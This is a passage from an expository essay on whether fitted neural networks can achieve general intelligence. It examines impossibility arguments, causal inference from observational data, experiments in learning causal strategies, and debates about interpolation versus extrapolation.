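Someone might repair the theorem by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures, perhaps including a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a text into a short string and is designed to be infeasible to reverse. Guerzhoy sees several obstacles. If the data include what people write on the paper, learning may become much easier, as Malach's theorem about intermediate steps would suggest. If programmers have already written the procedure as code, that code may be in the training data too. Some unlearnable behaviour is also uninteresting, because failing to learn it is no defect in the learner. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret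 random key. People cannot work out a hash function from examples of its outputs either, and we don't think them less intelligent for it.

A version of Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer or a repaired proof. The theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved general AI to be inevitable.

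Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also makes a more ambitious argument, about evolution. A physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP (roughly, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to believe that P = NP. A less dramatic possibility is that producing such creatures was never intractable. The argument bears only indirectly on Ingenia's task, because evolution did not work from samples of human behaviour and had billions of years. It is a better argument against the view that no feasible search of any kind could arrive at intelligence.

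### A world that does not repeat itself

Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers can only run models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being in a natural and social environment. Their argument does not rely on computational hardness, and its formal part is about ergodicity.

We can average a process over one very long run, or across a great many runs at one moment. If the process is ergodic, the two averages agree. Mathematically, a system is ergodic if we cannot divide its possible states into separate regions, each with nonzero probability, that it never leaves once inside. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the long-run average equals the average over all states. Landgrebe and Smith call a process non-ergodic if the long-run average does not exist, or if it can differ from the average across runs.

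They borrow an example from Ole Peters, a physicist who works on problems in economics. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But a gambler who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original wealth, so the typical multiplier per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, gamblers who start with $100 each will have about $13,150 on average, but the typical gambler will have about 52 cents, because a few very lucky people hold nearly all the money.

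Machine learning's guarantees assume that training cases and future cases come from the same distribution. Without that assumption, a low error on the training examples is not evidence of a low error in future. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, and that the distribution a system meets in use therefore always contains something that the training distribution did not. They conclude that it is impossible to sample human behaviour adequately, and that no machine will ever be generally intelligent.

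But a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Across many runs, half of all tosses are heads, but in any single run the share is 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. Yet if nine of the first ten tosses are heads, the first coin is about 43 million times as likely as the second to have produced them, and a learner can predict the rest about as well as anyone could. The gamble is also learnable because its odds and multipliers never change, so anyone who has watched a few hundred rounds can work out that the typical player will go broke.

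Landgrebe and Smith concede that real complex systems are less regular than the gamble. That is surely true, but then non-ergodicity is not what makes those systems hard. The difficulty has to come from new situations falling outside the training distribution, which is a separate claim and needs its own support.

### From "no guarantee" to "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the usual guarantee disappears if new situations keep falling outside the training distribution, but its absence doesn't prove that learning will fail. Networks large enough to memorise random labels were also outside the older guarantees, and they still classified new photographs successfully. The small program that halved its input before applying the fitted parabola worked far outside the range of its examples, because squaring follows the same rule there.

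How much change a learner can handle depends on the kind of change. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of work on sequence prediction, describes experiments with sources whose statistics stay fixed for a while and then switch. Networks trained on many such sources came close to the best predictions that probability theory allows. In effect, they had learned to notice a switch and adapt to it. But according to the review, success depends on how closely the new sources resemble the family used in training. Landgrebe and Smith would say that human life changes in ways that belong to no such family, which may be true, but they assert it without proving it.

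Landgrebe and Smith also answer two arguments from the other side. The first is universal approximation. They reply, correctly, that the theorem does not show that training will find the right parameters, and that it covers only a bounded range of inputs. They add that it assumes a fixed target function, which may not exist in a changing world. The number-guessing player in the previous section suggests an answer, since one fixed function covered the whole game. If the agent can observe a change in the world, that change is part of the input. The function may still be hard to learn. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a network's capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck, so their case too is about learning. In his taxonomy, Guerzhoy finds that this is true of a surprising number of sceptical arguments that at first seem to be about something else.

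The second argument comes from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer can simulate every finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and they think that modern physics does not support it.
- A simulation needs the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that.
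- Even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one course of events and could not predict an open environment.

The second answer is a good argument against trying to build AI by copying a brain particle by particle, but machine learning does not work that way. AlphaGo's engineers did not need a physical description of a Go player. The standard for the simulation in the third answer is too high, because a brain does not reliably predict an open environment either. A simulated brain that received the same signals would cope with surprises as well as the original.

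Landgrebe and Smith argue that anything less than a model of the whole system would fall short, because intoxication and psychiatric illness disturb only part of the brain's working and still do serious harm. That harm is evidence of what the brain depends on, but it doesn't follow that every other design must have the same parts.

The hardest question for Landgrebe and Smith's argument is how people cope with an open future. Everything a person has learned, and everything natural selection has built into the brain, comes from a finite past. If a finite past could never prepare a system for an open future, it could not have prepared us. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But they are also materialists, so by their own account a physical system with a finite history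 can have this ability.

Their remaining claim is that nobody can build another one, because people cannot produce the necessary mathematics, even with help from optimisation algorithms. They say only that they "do not think" people can do this. That forecast about engineering may turn out to be true, but the theorem about averages does not support it. They also predict that machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, because Malach's plain network was nearly always right when it multiplied pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. A weaker version, that machines will fail in sufficiently unfamiliar situations, raises a serious empirical question.

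### No free lunch

Guerzhoy mentions the no-free-lunch theorem, which seems at first to favour the sceptics. Under the theorem, no learning method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

A small example shows why. There are eight strings of three bits. Suppose a learner has seen the correct label, 0 or 1, for six of them and must guess the other two. The missing labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If the learner guesses 11, it gets zero, one, one and two labels right in those four cases, respectively, for an average of one. Every other guess also averages one. So if all four cases are equally likely, the six known labels don't help, and no method does better on average than flipping a coin.

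The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so if it ruled out learning it would rule out ours. It doesn't, because the functions that occur in the world are not drawn at random from all the possible ones. Almost all functions of 100 bits are patternless lists of labels too long for any computer to store. A learner whose inductive bias suits the functions that do occur can do much better than average on them, but it must do worse on functions it will never encounter. Convolutional networks, for example, build in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and Guerzhoy credits this kind of bias with the early success on ImageNet. He adds that a suitable bias for general intelligence might exist and never be found. But to rule out general intelligence, the impossibility arguments would have to show that no suitable bias exists or that nobody could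 find it, and neither argument shows either of these things.

Inductive bias also matters for computation. The data in the eight-string example did not contain enough information, but in Perfect-vs-Chance they usually do. Suppose we know that a perfect program exists and is at most 1,000 bits long. By the bound that Wilson uses, about 35,000 examples are enough to be 99% sure that any program within that limit that fits them all has an error rate below 10%. The learner must still find such a program among some 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates, and with the wrong inductive bias it may never do so.

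### A tiny circuit and a folded protein

A reader's comment under Davis's essay, *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, gives two examples of how badly intuition predicts which functions are learnable. The first is noisy sparse parity. The learner sees random strings of bits with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings. As in the earlier parity problem, it has to find out which bits affect the label, but here only a few do, and a small share of the labels are wrong. If those bits are at positions 1, 3 and 9, the string 101000001 has a one at all three, so its label should be 1.

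Suppose there are 30 hidden positions in strings of 1,000 bits, and one label in ten is wrong. A circuit of 29 small gates computes the true parity, and about 1,200 examples contain enough information to identify the positions. But there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ groups of 30 positions to consider. The errors spoil the shortcut of solving linear equations, and a near miss gives no encouragement. A guess with 29 of the 30 positions right agrees with the labels only half the time, exactly like a guess with none right. Theorists believe that no efficient method exists, although they have not proved it. (If the number of hidden positions stays fixed while the strings get longer, trying every group takes only polynomial time. The commenter's claim that the cost is exponential fits cases where the number of positions grows too.)

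The second case is protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the problem is to predict the shape from the sequence. The problem looked hopeless. The commenter recalls that hundreds of scientists spent decades looking for regularities, that others tried to simulate the folding on supercomputers, and that the drug industry had billions of dollars at stake. The data are also noisy. Neural networks learned to make the predictions anyway. The commenter's phrase "learn it all" is too strong, but networks now predict the shapes of a great many proteins well.

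The commenter asks what measure would make parity complicated and protein folding simple. Circuit size does not, since the parity circuit is tiny. Another reader suggests that parity is harder than it sounds, because each error flips an answer completely, and that protein folding is easier than it sounds, because otherwise evolution could not have solved it. Evolution never had to predict a shape, since physics does the folding, but natural selection has kept proteins that fold reliably, so the sequences found in living things are far from random. Partial knowledge probably helps with proteins too, as it does with the staircase functions that Danhofer and colleagues discuss, because a model that gets one stretch of the chain right has already made progress.

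Nobody has a measure that we could have used to predict which problem networks could learn, and this is as much a difficulty for optimists as for sceptics. Some parts of general intelligence could resemble parity. People learn language and practical skills from a limited number of examples, which is some evidence against this. But people start with a bias that evolved over a very long time, and engineers may not find one as good.

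According to a further comment, parity is hard only for a learner that cannot choose its examples. Otherwise, the learner can take any string, flip one bit and see whether the label changes. If it does, that bit is at one of the hidden positions. With 1,000 bits, the learner can test every position about twenty times, taking the majority result to correct for errors, which requires about 20,000 questions in total. A network trained on a fixed collection of examples cannot ask these questions, and neither can Dr. Ingenia, who may use any learning method but sees only the situations that happen to turn up.

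## Whether data without intervention can teach cause and effect

Flipping one bit of a string to see whether its label changes is a small experiment. Judea Pearl objects that most machine learning systems never run experiments and only look for patterns in the data they receive. He argued this in *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview known for the phrase "just curve fitting".

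In the 1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which let a program infer, for example, that a traveller with a fever and aches probably has malaria. He won the Turing Award largely for that work. By 2018 he saw deep learning as a more powerful way of doing the same thing, finding regularities in data. He said he was "very impressed" by how many problems it had solved, but he argued, as a matter of mathematical fact, that we cannot work out from regularities alone what would happen if we acted.

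One of his examples is a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm, so a low reading is a good reason to expect one, but nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down. An equation relating the reading to the weather works equally well in both directions, so it doesn't record which of the two causes the other. Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

- **Seeing.** How likely is Y when we observe that X has the value x? We write this P(Y | X = x). How likely is a storm when the barometer is low?
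- **Doing.** How likely is Y if we set X to x ourselves? This is P(Y | do(X = x)), and setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention. How likely is a storm if we push the needle down?
- **Imagining.** Given what actually happened, what would have happened if X had been different? Pearl's example is "What if I had finished high school?"

Pearl makes "doing" precise with a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable is produced by other variables and by chance. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

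### Two models with identical data

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and we have a long list of observed pairs. In the copying model, X is the result of a fair coin toss and Y copies X. In the hidden-coin model, someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and both X and Y copy it.

| Quantity | Copying model | Hidden-coin model |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 1 | 1 |
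| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose X and Y are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. This could happen because Y copies X or because a hidden coin sets both. Setting X to 1 would make Y equal 1 in the first case but have no effect on Y in the second. A network trained on a billion of these pairs would predict Y from X perfectly in either case. But the same training data would give the same network, so if we used it to predict what happens when we set X to 1, it would be wrong in at least one case.

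Similarly, experiments can leave open what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose a randomised trial shows that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone else. Both explanations predict the same result for every trial that gives each patient either the drug or nothing. But an untreated patient who stayed ill would have recovered with the drug only if the second explanation is true.

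The computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal model, complete knowledge of the answers at one level leaves some questions at a higher level open. "Almost every" means that a model with randomly chosen probabilities would have zero chance of being an exception. Under the theorem, observation may still reveal some effects, but it almost never reveals all of them.

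*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this result for neural networks. It builds a causal model out of networks, one for each variable, and each network takes as input the variable's causes and some random numbers. For every causal model with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops, some model made of networks gives exactly the same answers at all three levels. Networks can therefore represent cause and effect, but the paper also proves that matching the observed data almost never guarantees the right answers about interventions. Networks could represent either of the coin models, and training on the observed pairs can't determine which one is right.

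Xia and colleagues conclude that a learner with only observations also needs assumptions about how the data arose. The figures in this invented example show how much can depend on one assumption:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 90 of 100 | 320 of 400 |
| High blood pressure | 200 of 400 | 40 of 100 |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

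Suppose the nurses measured blood pressure before treatment, and the doctors gave the drug mainly to patients with high pressure, who were less likely to recover anyway. Then we should compare patients within each blood-pressure group and weight the groups by their size. If everyone took the drug, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% would recover. If nobody took it, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% would recover, so the drug helps.

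Now suppose the nurses measured blood pressure afterwards, nothing in particular determined who took the drug, and the drug itself raises blood pressure. The rise is then one of the drug's effects, so we should compare the totals, and the drug lowers the recovery rate from 72% to 58%. The table is the same in both cases, so we can't decide whether to prescribe the drug without knowing how the hospital collected the figures. Xia and colleagues show how to build such knowledge into the networks as an inductive bias. Their method then works out whether the assumptions and the data together determine the effect and, if they do, estimates it.

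The hierarchy theorem limits what any learner can infer from a certain kind of data, whether or not it works by curve fitting. A statistician with only the list of coin results would be equally stuck. In a sentence from *The Book of Why* (2018) that Xia and colleagues quote, Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie themselves say that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions as long as they use only observational data and have no causal model. Whether this limit applies to real systems depends on whether they meet those conditions.

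### Interventions made and interventions reported

Systems trained by reinforcement learning are not limited to data without intervention, because they act. A program learning Pong moves the paddle and sees what happens to the ball. If a learner could set X to 1 ten times, Y would equal 1 all ten times in the copying model, but the chance of that happening in the hidden-coin model would be 1 in 1,024.

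Language models are a harder case, because most of their training is predicting existing text. Fokoué (2026) argues in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that virtually all of them learn only from observational data and are therefore provably restricted to the first level. If they seem to reason about causes, he says, they must be relying on regularities in their training text.

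But that text is full of reports of interventions. People write about clinical trials, repairs that worked, and what happened when they changed one line of a program. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data when someone else reads them. If a document truthfully reports that researchers set X to 1 a hundred times and Y came up 1 about half the time, a learner that understands it can rule out the copying model as surely as the researchers could. So the theorem does not apply to a language model in the way Fokoué suggests, though it still applies to any question on which the text contains neither interventions nor sound assumptions.

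Early chatbots surprised people who had expected the theorem to settle the question. A causality researcher interviewed for Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* recalls expecting language models to fail because they had no data from interventions. He asked ChatGPT whether smoking causes lung cancer, and then whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it answered both correctly. Those questions are easy to answer from memory, but they go beyond correlation, which is the same in both directions.

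### How Pearl's view has changed

Pearl had already made part of his case as a point about research strategy. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), he imagines starting with a network as simple as an amoeba and letting it interact with its environment, mutate and reproduce until it has the intellect of an Einstein. He accepts that evolution may have worked this way, but thinks it is far too slow to be a good plan for machine learning. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to act on existing models of how epidemics spread.

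The paper also describes an email exchange between Pearl and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the paper by Xia and colleagues. They discussed whether causal reasoning is one more inductive bias within machine learning, or whether machine learning supplements causal inference. Pearl took the second view. He compared discovering causal structure without knowing the theory to looking for a needle in a haystack without ever having seen a needle.

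In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), an interview with Mackenzie for Amstat News about ChatGPT and GPT-4, Pearl said that he had to reconsider his proof because the training text may already contain causal information. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, an essay about the interview, calls this a partial "oops". Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, go further and argue that models like GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, although they think his causal models are still valuable. Their conclusion is fair when applied to the prediction that such systems would not get past the first level of the ladder. Pearl's proof still holds, because it did not cover data that contains causal information.

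Pearl is still not optimistic about language models. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast Making Sense, he told the host, Sam Harris, that the models do impressive work but do not bring us much closer to general intelligence, and that scaling them up will not be enough. His reason was that they summarise models of the world that people have already written down, and do not discover such models from data. For instance, a language model learns about a treatment from what doctors concluded from the hospital's figures. Harris asked whether it could be given the figures too. Pearl replied that under the hierarchy this would not be enough, because correlations do not yield causes without further information.

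This objection is narrower than the one from 2018. Pearl accepts that a language model can pick up causal knowledge, but denies that it can produce new causal knowledge from raw observations. Doctors can't do that either, unless they also know how the figures came about or can run a trial. In the same conversation, Pearl said that an intelligent system has to explore, like a baby in a crib learning why one toy makes a noise and another doesn't. He also saw no computational barrier to machines one day surpassing us. So his remaining disagreement with the optimists is largely about whether fitted systems can learn to explore and to interpret what they find.

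### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system can learn to do experiments without doing any during training. Their simplest setting has five variables, A to E, with a new random causal structure in each episode. The agent has five turns to set variables and watch the others. It then gets a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and must choose an intervention that achieves it.

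The agent trained only by imitation, learning to predict the next move in records of an expert that set each variable in turn, worked out the structure and then took the best action. In these records D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. The researchers then let the agent act for itself in structures where D was the strongest influence on E. The network had no built-in assumption that the five variables were interchangeable, so it might easily have learned that D is useless for raising E.

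The agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Simple rules can also earn a good reward here, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four of them. One rule repeated whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the goal variable, another repeated the one that had changed that variable most, and two used only correlations. The agent's choices matched the best action significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen that set during training.

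This result is compatible with the hierarchy theorem because the agent learned a procedure for finding the structure of a new episode through its own interventions, and did not get that structure from its training data. In a follow-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that the agent had to intervene at test time, since watching the variables was not enough.

They also tried a visual task in which the agent earns a reward for picking up the odd one out among several objects. Only one feature counts in each episode, either colour, shape or texture, and the agent can find out which by transforming an object with a magic wand and then picking it up. Imitation alone worked less well here. The agents learned much more readily when they also had to predict short explanations, for example that shape is the feature that counts and this object is the only square one.

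Agents could even learn from explanations which feature to use when the rest of their training data left this completely ambiguous. In one set of training records, the rewarded object was always unique in all three features at once, so the rewards did not show which one counted. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

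The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The researchers described the odd-one-out task in words and put four solved episodes in the prompt. Only two of the three features mattered in those episodes, and the model then had to solve a new episode in which the third mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations and written reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with a very good prompt.

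Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the causal structures were small and had no feedback loops, that each network was built for its task, and that the range of possible experiments was narrow. The training records also came from an expert who already knew how to experiment. They expect systems that also learn by acting to do better, partly because pure imitation gives little practice in recovering from mistakes. An imitator can also mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence about the world, which is a problem for any predictor that starts to pursue goals. The experiments refute the claim that passive training can never produce a system that experiments and uses the results, but they don't show how well this ability carries over to messier problems.

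### What robust behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it is robust to a large enough set of changes to that environment. The agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis or a bet, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Each change is an intervention on the environment's variables, and the agent is told what has changed. It is robust if it still decides well without further training.

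A bet on Y from the coin example shows the idea behind the proof. The agent wins if it guesses Y correctly. We tell it that we will set Y to 0 with probability q, and otherwise set X to 1. Let p stand for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the quantity that observation could not determine. A bet on 1 wins with probability (1 − q)p, so a good agent bets on 1 while this is above one half and on 0 once it falls below. In the copying model p is 1, and the agent switches at q = 0.5. If p were 0.8, it would switch at q = 0.375. In the hidden-coin model p is 0.5, and the agent bets on 0 for any q above zero.

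Someone who only watches the bets can therefore calculate p. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, a suitable series of such mixtures reveals the whole causal structure and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff, including variables the agent never sees. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is approximate, and for small losses its errors grow in proportion to the loss. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for robust decisions.

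Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot try out random decisions to see what happens. To judge correctly which patients are at risk, the doctor must know how the treatment affects various diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. According to the theorem, a medical AI with the same skill must have learned the same relationships.

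Here, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's decisions across all the possible changes, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. The definition doesn't require anyone to find a diagram of causes inside the network, or the agent to reason in steps that we would recognise as causal.

Both sides can use this result. Pearl's supporters can say that it confirms his view that general intelligence requires knowledge of causes. Combined with the hierarchy theorem, it also implies that a system with nothing but observational data and no further assumptions cannot be robust in this sense. Richens and Everitt say that training won't produce a causal model that the training data don't determine. Defenders of curve fitting can point out that the theorem applies regardless of the agent's design or training. No one has to build in special machinery for causal reasoning, because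 any training that makes a system robust enough also gives it a causal model. Both readings can be right, because the theorem doesn't establish whether any existing system is robust enough.

The theorem also requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, and with every mixture of those interventions, which probably no person could do. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have learned part of the causal model. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is true of a diagnosis but not of steering a car. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and a 2025 theorem about world models covers agents that pursue goals over many steps.

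### Tests with the names removed

Pearl proposed a mini-Turing test, in which we tell a machine a simple story and see whether it can answer questions about causes as well as a three-year-old can. Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, expects language models to pass eventually, but thinks they could do so without grasping what an intervention is, in which case it is a bad test. For example, a model that has read many times that smoking causes cancer can answer a question about smoking without using the details of the story.

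Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, try to separate the two explanations by replacing the important words in three existing tests with placeholders. "Smoking" becomes X₁ and "cancer" becomes X₂, while the numbers and the rest of the wording stay the same. One of the tests, CLadder, consists of yes-or-no questions with the probabilities supplied. The other two, CRASS and e-CARE, are multiple-choice tests about everyday causes and effects.

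One CLadder question is whether taking certain drugs increases the chance of freckles. Among patients not assigned the drug treatment, 18% took the drugs and 30% had freckles. Among those assigned it, 59% took the drugs and 29% had freckles. If the assignment can affect freckles only through the drugs, we can estimate the drugs' effect by dividing the change in freckles by the change in drug-taking. This gives −0.01/0.41, or about −0.02, so the answer is no. Qwen2.5-14B's answer was no, with 99.5% confidence. When the question used placeholders, the model's answer was yes, with 52.7% confidence.

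The average scores below are given separately for the five small models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) and the nine large ones (70 billion to about a trillion). The CLadder scores are for questions about interventions.

| Test | Score from guessing | Small models, original | Small models, placeholders | Large models, original | Large models, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | about 50% | 61.8% | 54.2% | 64.2% | 57.5% |
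| CRASS | about 25% | 74.8% | 47.8% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | about 50% | 68.3% | 57.2% | 81.1% | 63.0% |

The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out one model that gave the same answer to every question. On CLadder, replacing familiar words with placeholders lowered scores about as much for large models as for small ones. The small models' scores fell most on topics where most readers already know what causes what. They fell 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on smoking, but rose about 9 on water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning without the familiar words.

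For CLadder, this is good evidence that the models relied heavily on what they already knew. The other two tests are less informative because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in them. A question might ask what would have happened if a man who dropped a glass had dropped a pillow instead. Nobody can answer that once the glass and the pillow have become X₂ and X₃, because the answer depends on knowing about glass. A lower score on such questions therefore does not show that the models lack causal reasoning.

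Some of the CLadder questions may also have become garbled. In the freckles example, the printed placeholder version ends by asking about X₂ ("treatment") when it should ask about X₃ ("freckles"). Yu and Zhou argue that general confusion cannot explain the losses, because the small models' scores did not drop on questions about plain observation. But those models had scored only 50.8% on these questions to begin with, which is close to guessing, so their scores had little room to drop.

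The large models in the study are also not the most capable systems of 2026. Yu and Zhou describe them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, and left out closed commercial models. They also allowed only a bare answer, with no written working, so a model had to do the division in the freckles question in a single pass. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, lost less on all three tests (3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE), though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. When the prompt included five solved questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 72.2% on the placeholder version of CLadder, compared with 64.0% on the original wording without them, so it could evidently do more with the supplied numbers than its bare answers had suggested.

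## Whether a fitted function can cope with new situations

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that fitted models fail whenever a task departs far enough from their training data, and that this is a flaw of curve fitting itself. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a big parametric curve that works like a database, which he calls an "interpolative database". Training stores patterns and small text-processing routines in the parameters, which then stay frozen. A prompt retrieves one of these items or a blend of several, as when someone asks how to sort a list and wants the answer in the style of a pirate.

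One of his examples is an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. Another is the question of whether ten kilos of steel weigh more than one kilo of feathers. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, because a trick version in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web.

Chollet distinguishes local generalisation, the ability to handle small variations such as a new camera angle on a cat, from extreme generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike any met before with little or no new data. He says a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the Moon, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few. He therefore defines intelligence as the ratio of the range of new situations a system can handle to the experience and built-in knowledge it started from.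 Skill at chess or a bar exam is weak evidence of intelligence by this measure, because engineers can increase skill by adding data.

He also holds that nothing is ever wholly new. He thinks the world consists of a fairly small number of elements that recur in endless combinations, and that intelligence means extracting and recombining them. Someone from the 17th century could make sense of a jet plane as a large metal bird. If the future had nothing in common with the past, no amount of intelligence would help. His objection is therefore narrower than the comparison with a database suggests, since blending stored patterns also recombines them. He denies that a trained network can combine what it knows into something new while working on a task.

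### Fitting a function or reasoning with a model

In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017) responds to a similar concern by distinguishing two ways of building AI. A model-based system finds a dog wearing a hat in a photograph by reasoning with stored knowledge about dogs and hats, using logic or probability. A function-based system evaluates a function that was fitted to map pixels to labels.

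Darwiche accepts that every behaviour, intelligent or not, is a function from inputs to outputs. He asks whether that function is compact enough to evaluate quickly, without reasoning, and whether we can estimate it from available data. Deep learning showed that both are possible for recognising many objects and for some speech and text tasks. In his view, this surprising discovery was much more about the tasks than about neural networks, which textbooks had long described as able to capture any relationship between inputs and outputs.

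Darwiche also thought that the field had quietly lowered its standards. Early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of perfection. By 2017 people mostly used such programs to read foreign web pages, where any translation that conveys the gist is better than none. He compared the abilities of networks to those of animals, many of which see or navigate better than machines do. When someone objected that no animal plays Go, he replied that AlphaGo was not a single fitted function, because it also relied heavily on search and other older techniques.

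The claim that we learn about the tasks from a network's successes is hard to test, because whenever a network masters something new, we can say that the task turned out to be one of the simple ones. To make the claim testable, someone has to name in advance some tasks that need reasoning. Language models that write a chain of thought also blur Darwiche's distinction. They work through a problem in steps, as a model-based system does, but they learned to do so by fitting.

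### Inside and outside the convex hull

People often object that networks can only interpolate. With one input, interpolating means predicting a value between known points. With more inputs, the usual definition relies on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predictions for points inside the hull count as interpolation, and those for points outside it as extrapolation.

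Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, by this definition, networks that work with images almost never interpolate. Suppose we have 1,000 examples, each described by 3,072 independent numbers. For any one of those numbers, the chance that a new example has a higher or lower value than all the others is 2 in 1,001. One such value is enough to put the example outside the hull, because an average cannot be larger than the largest value that goes into it or smaller than the smallest. Only about 0.2% of new examples have no such value among their 3,072 numbers. Even those may lie outside the hull, because some combination of their numbers may be higher or lower than in all the other examples. The numbers in a real picture are not independent, so there are fewer separate chances of an extreme value, but the tendency is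 the same.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d examples, and to one if there are more. In 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion examples. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), this happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies close to its boundary. Shrinking a 100-dimensional ball to 95% of its radius, for instance, leaves only 0.6% of its volume.

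They also tested real photographs, and found that the share of new images inside the hull fell exponentially as they considered more pixels. The same happened when they used a trained network's internal description of each image, a list of 512 numbers. 90% of new ImageNet pictures were inside the hull when they used 10 of those numbers, 26% when they used 20, and 1% when they used 30. So a network that correctly classifies new photographs is extrapolating, and the claim that networks can only interpolate is false if taken literally.

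But the hull is a poor measure of novelty. If all our examples lie on a circle, any new point on the circle is outside the polygon they form, even if it sits in a tiny gap between two neighbours, where no one would call it unfamiliar. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, measured the hull in the few dimensions along which the activity of a network's last hidden layer really varies. Most test images lay inside that hull, but being inside it did not seem to be what mattered for performance. According to *Over-parameterization* (2022), test images all lie outside the hull of the original training data, but only to a limited extent.

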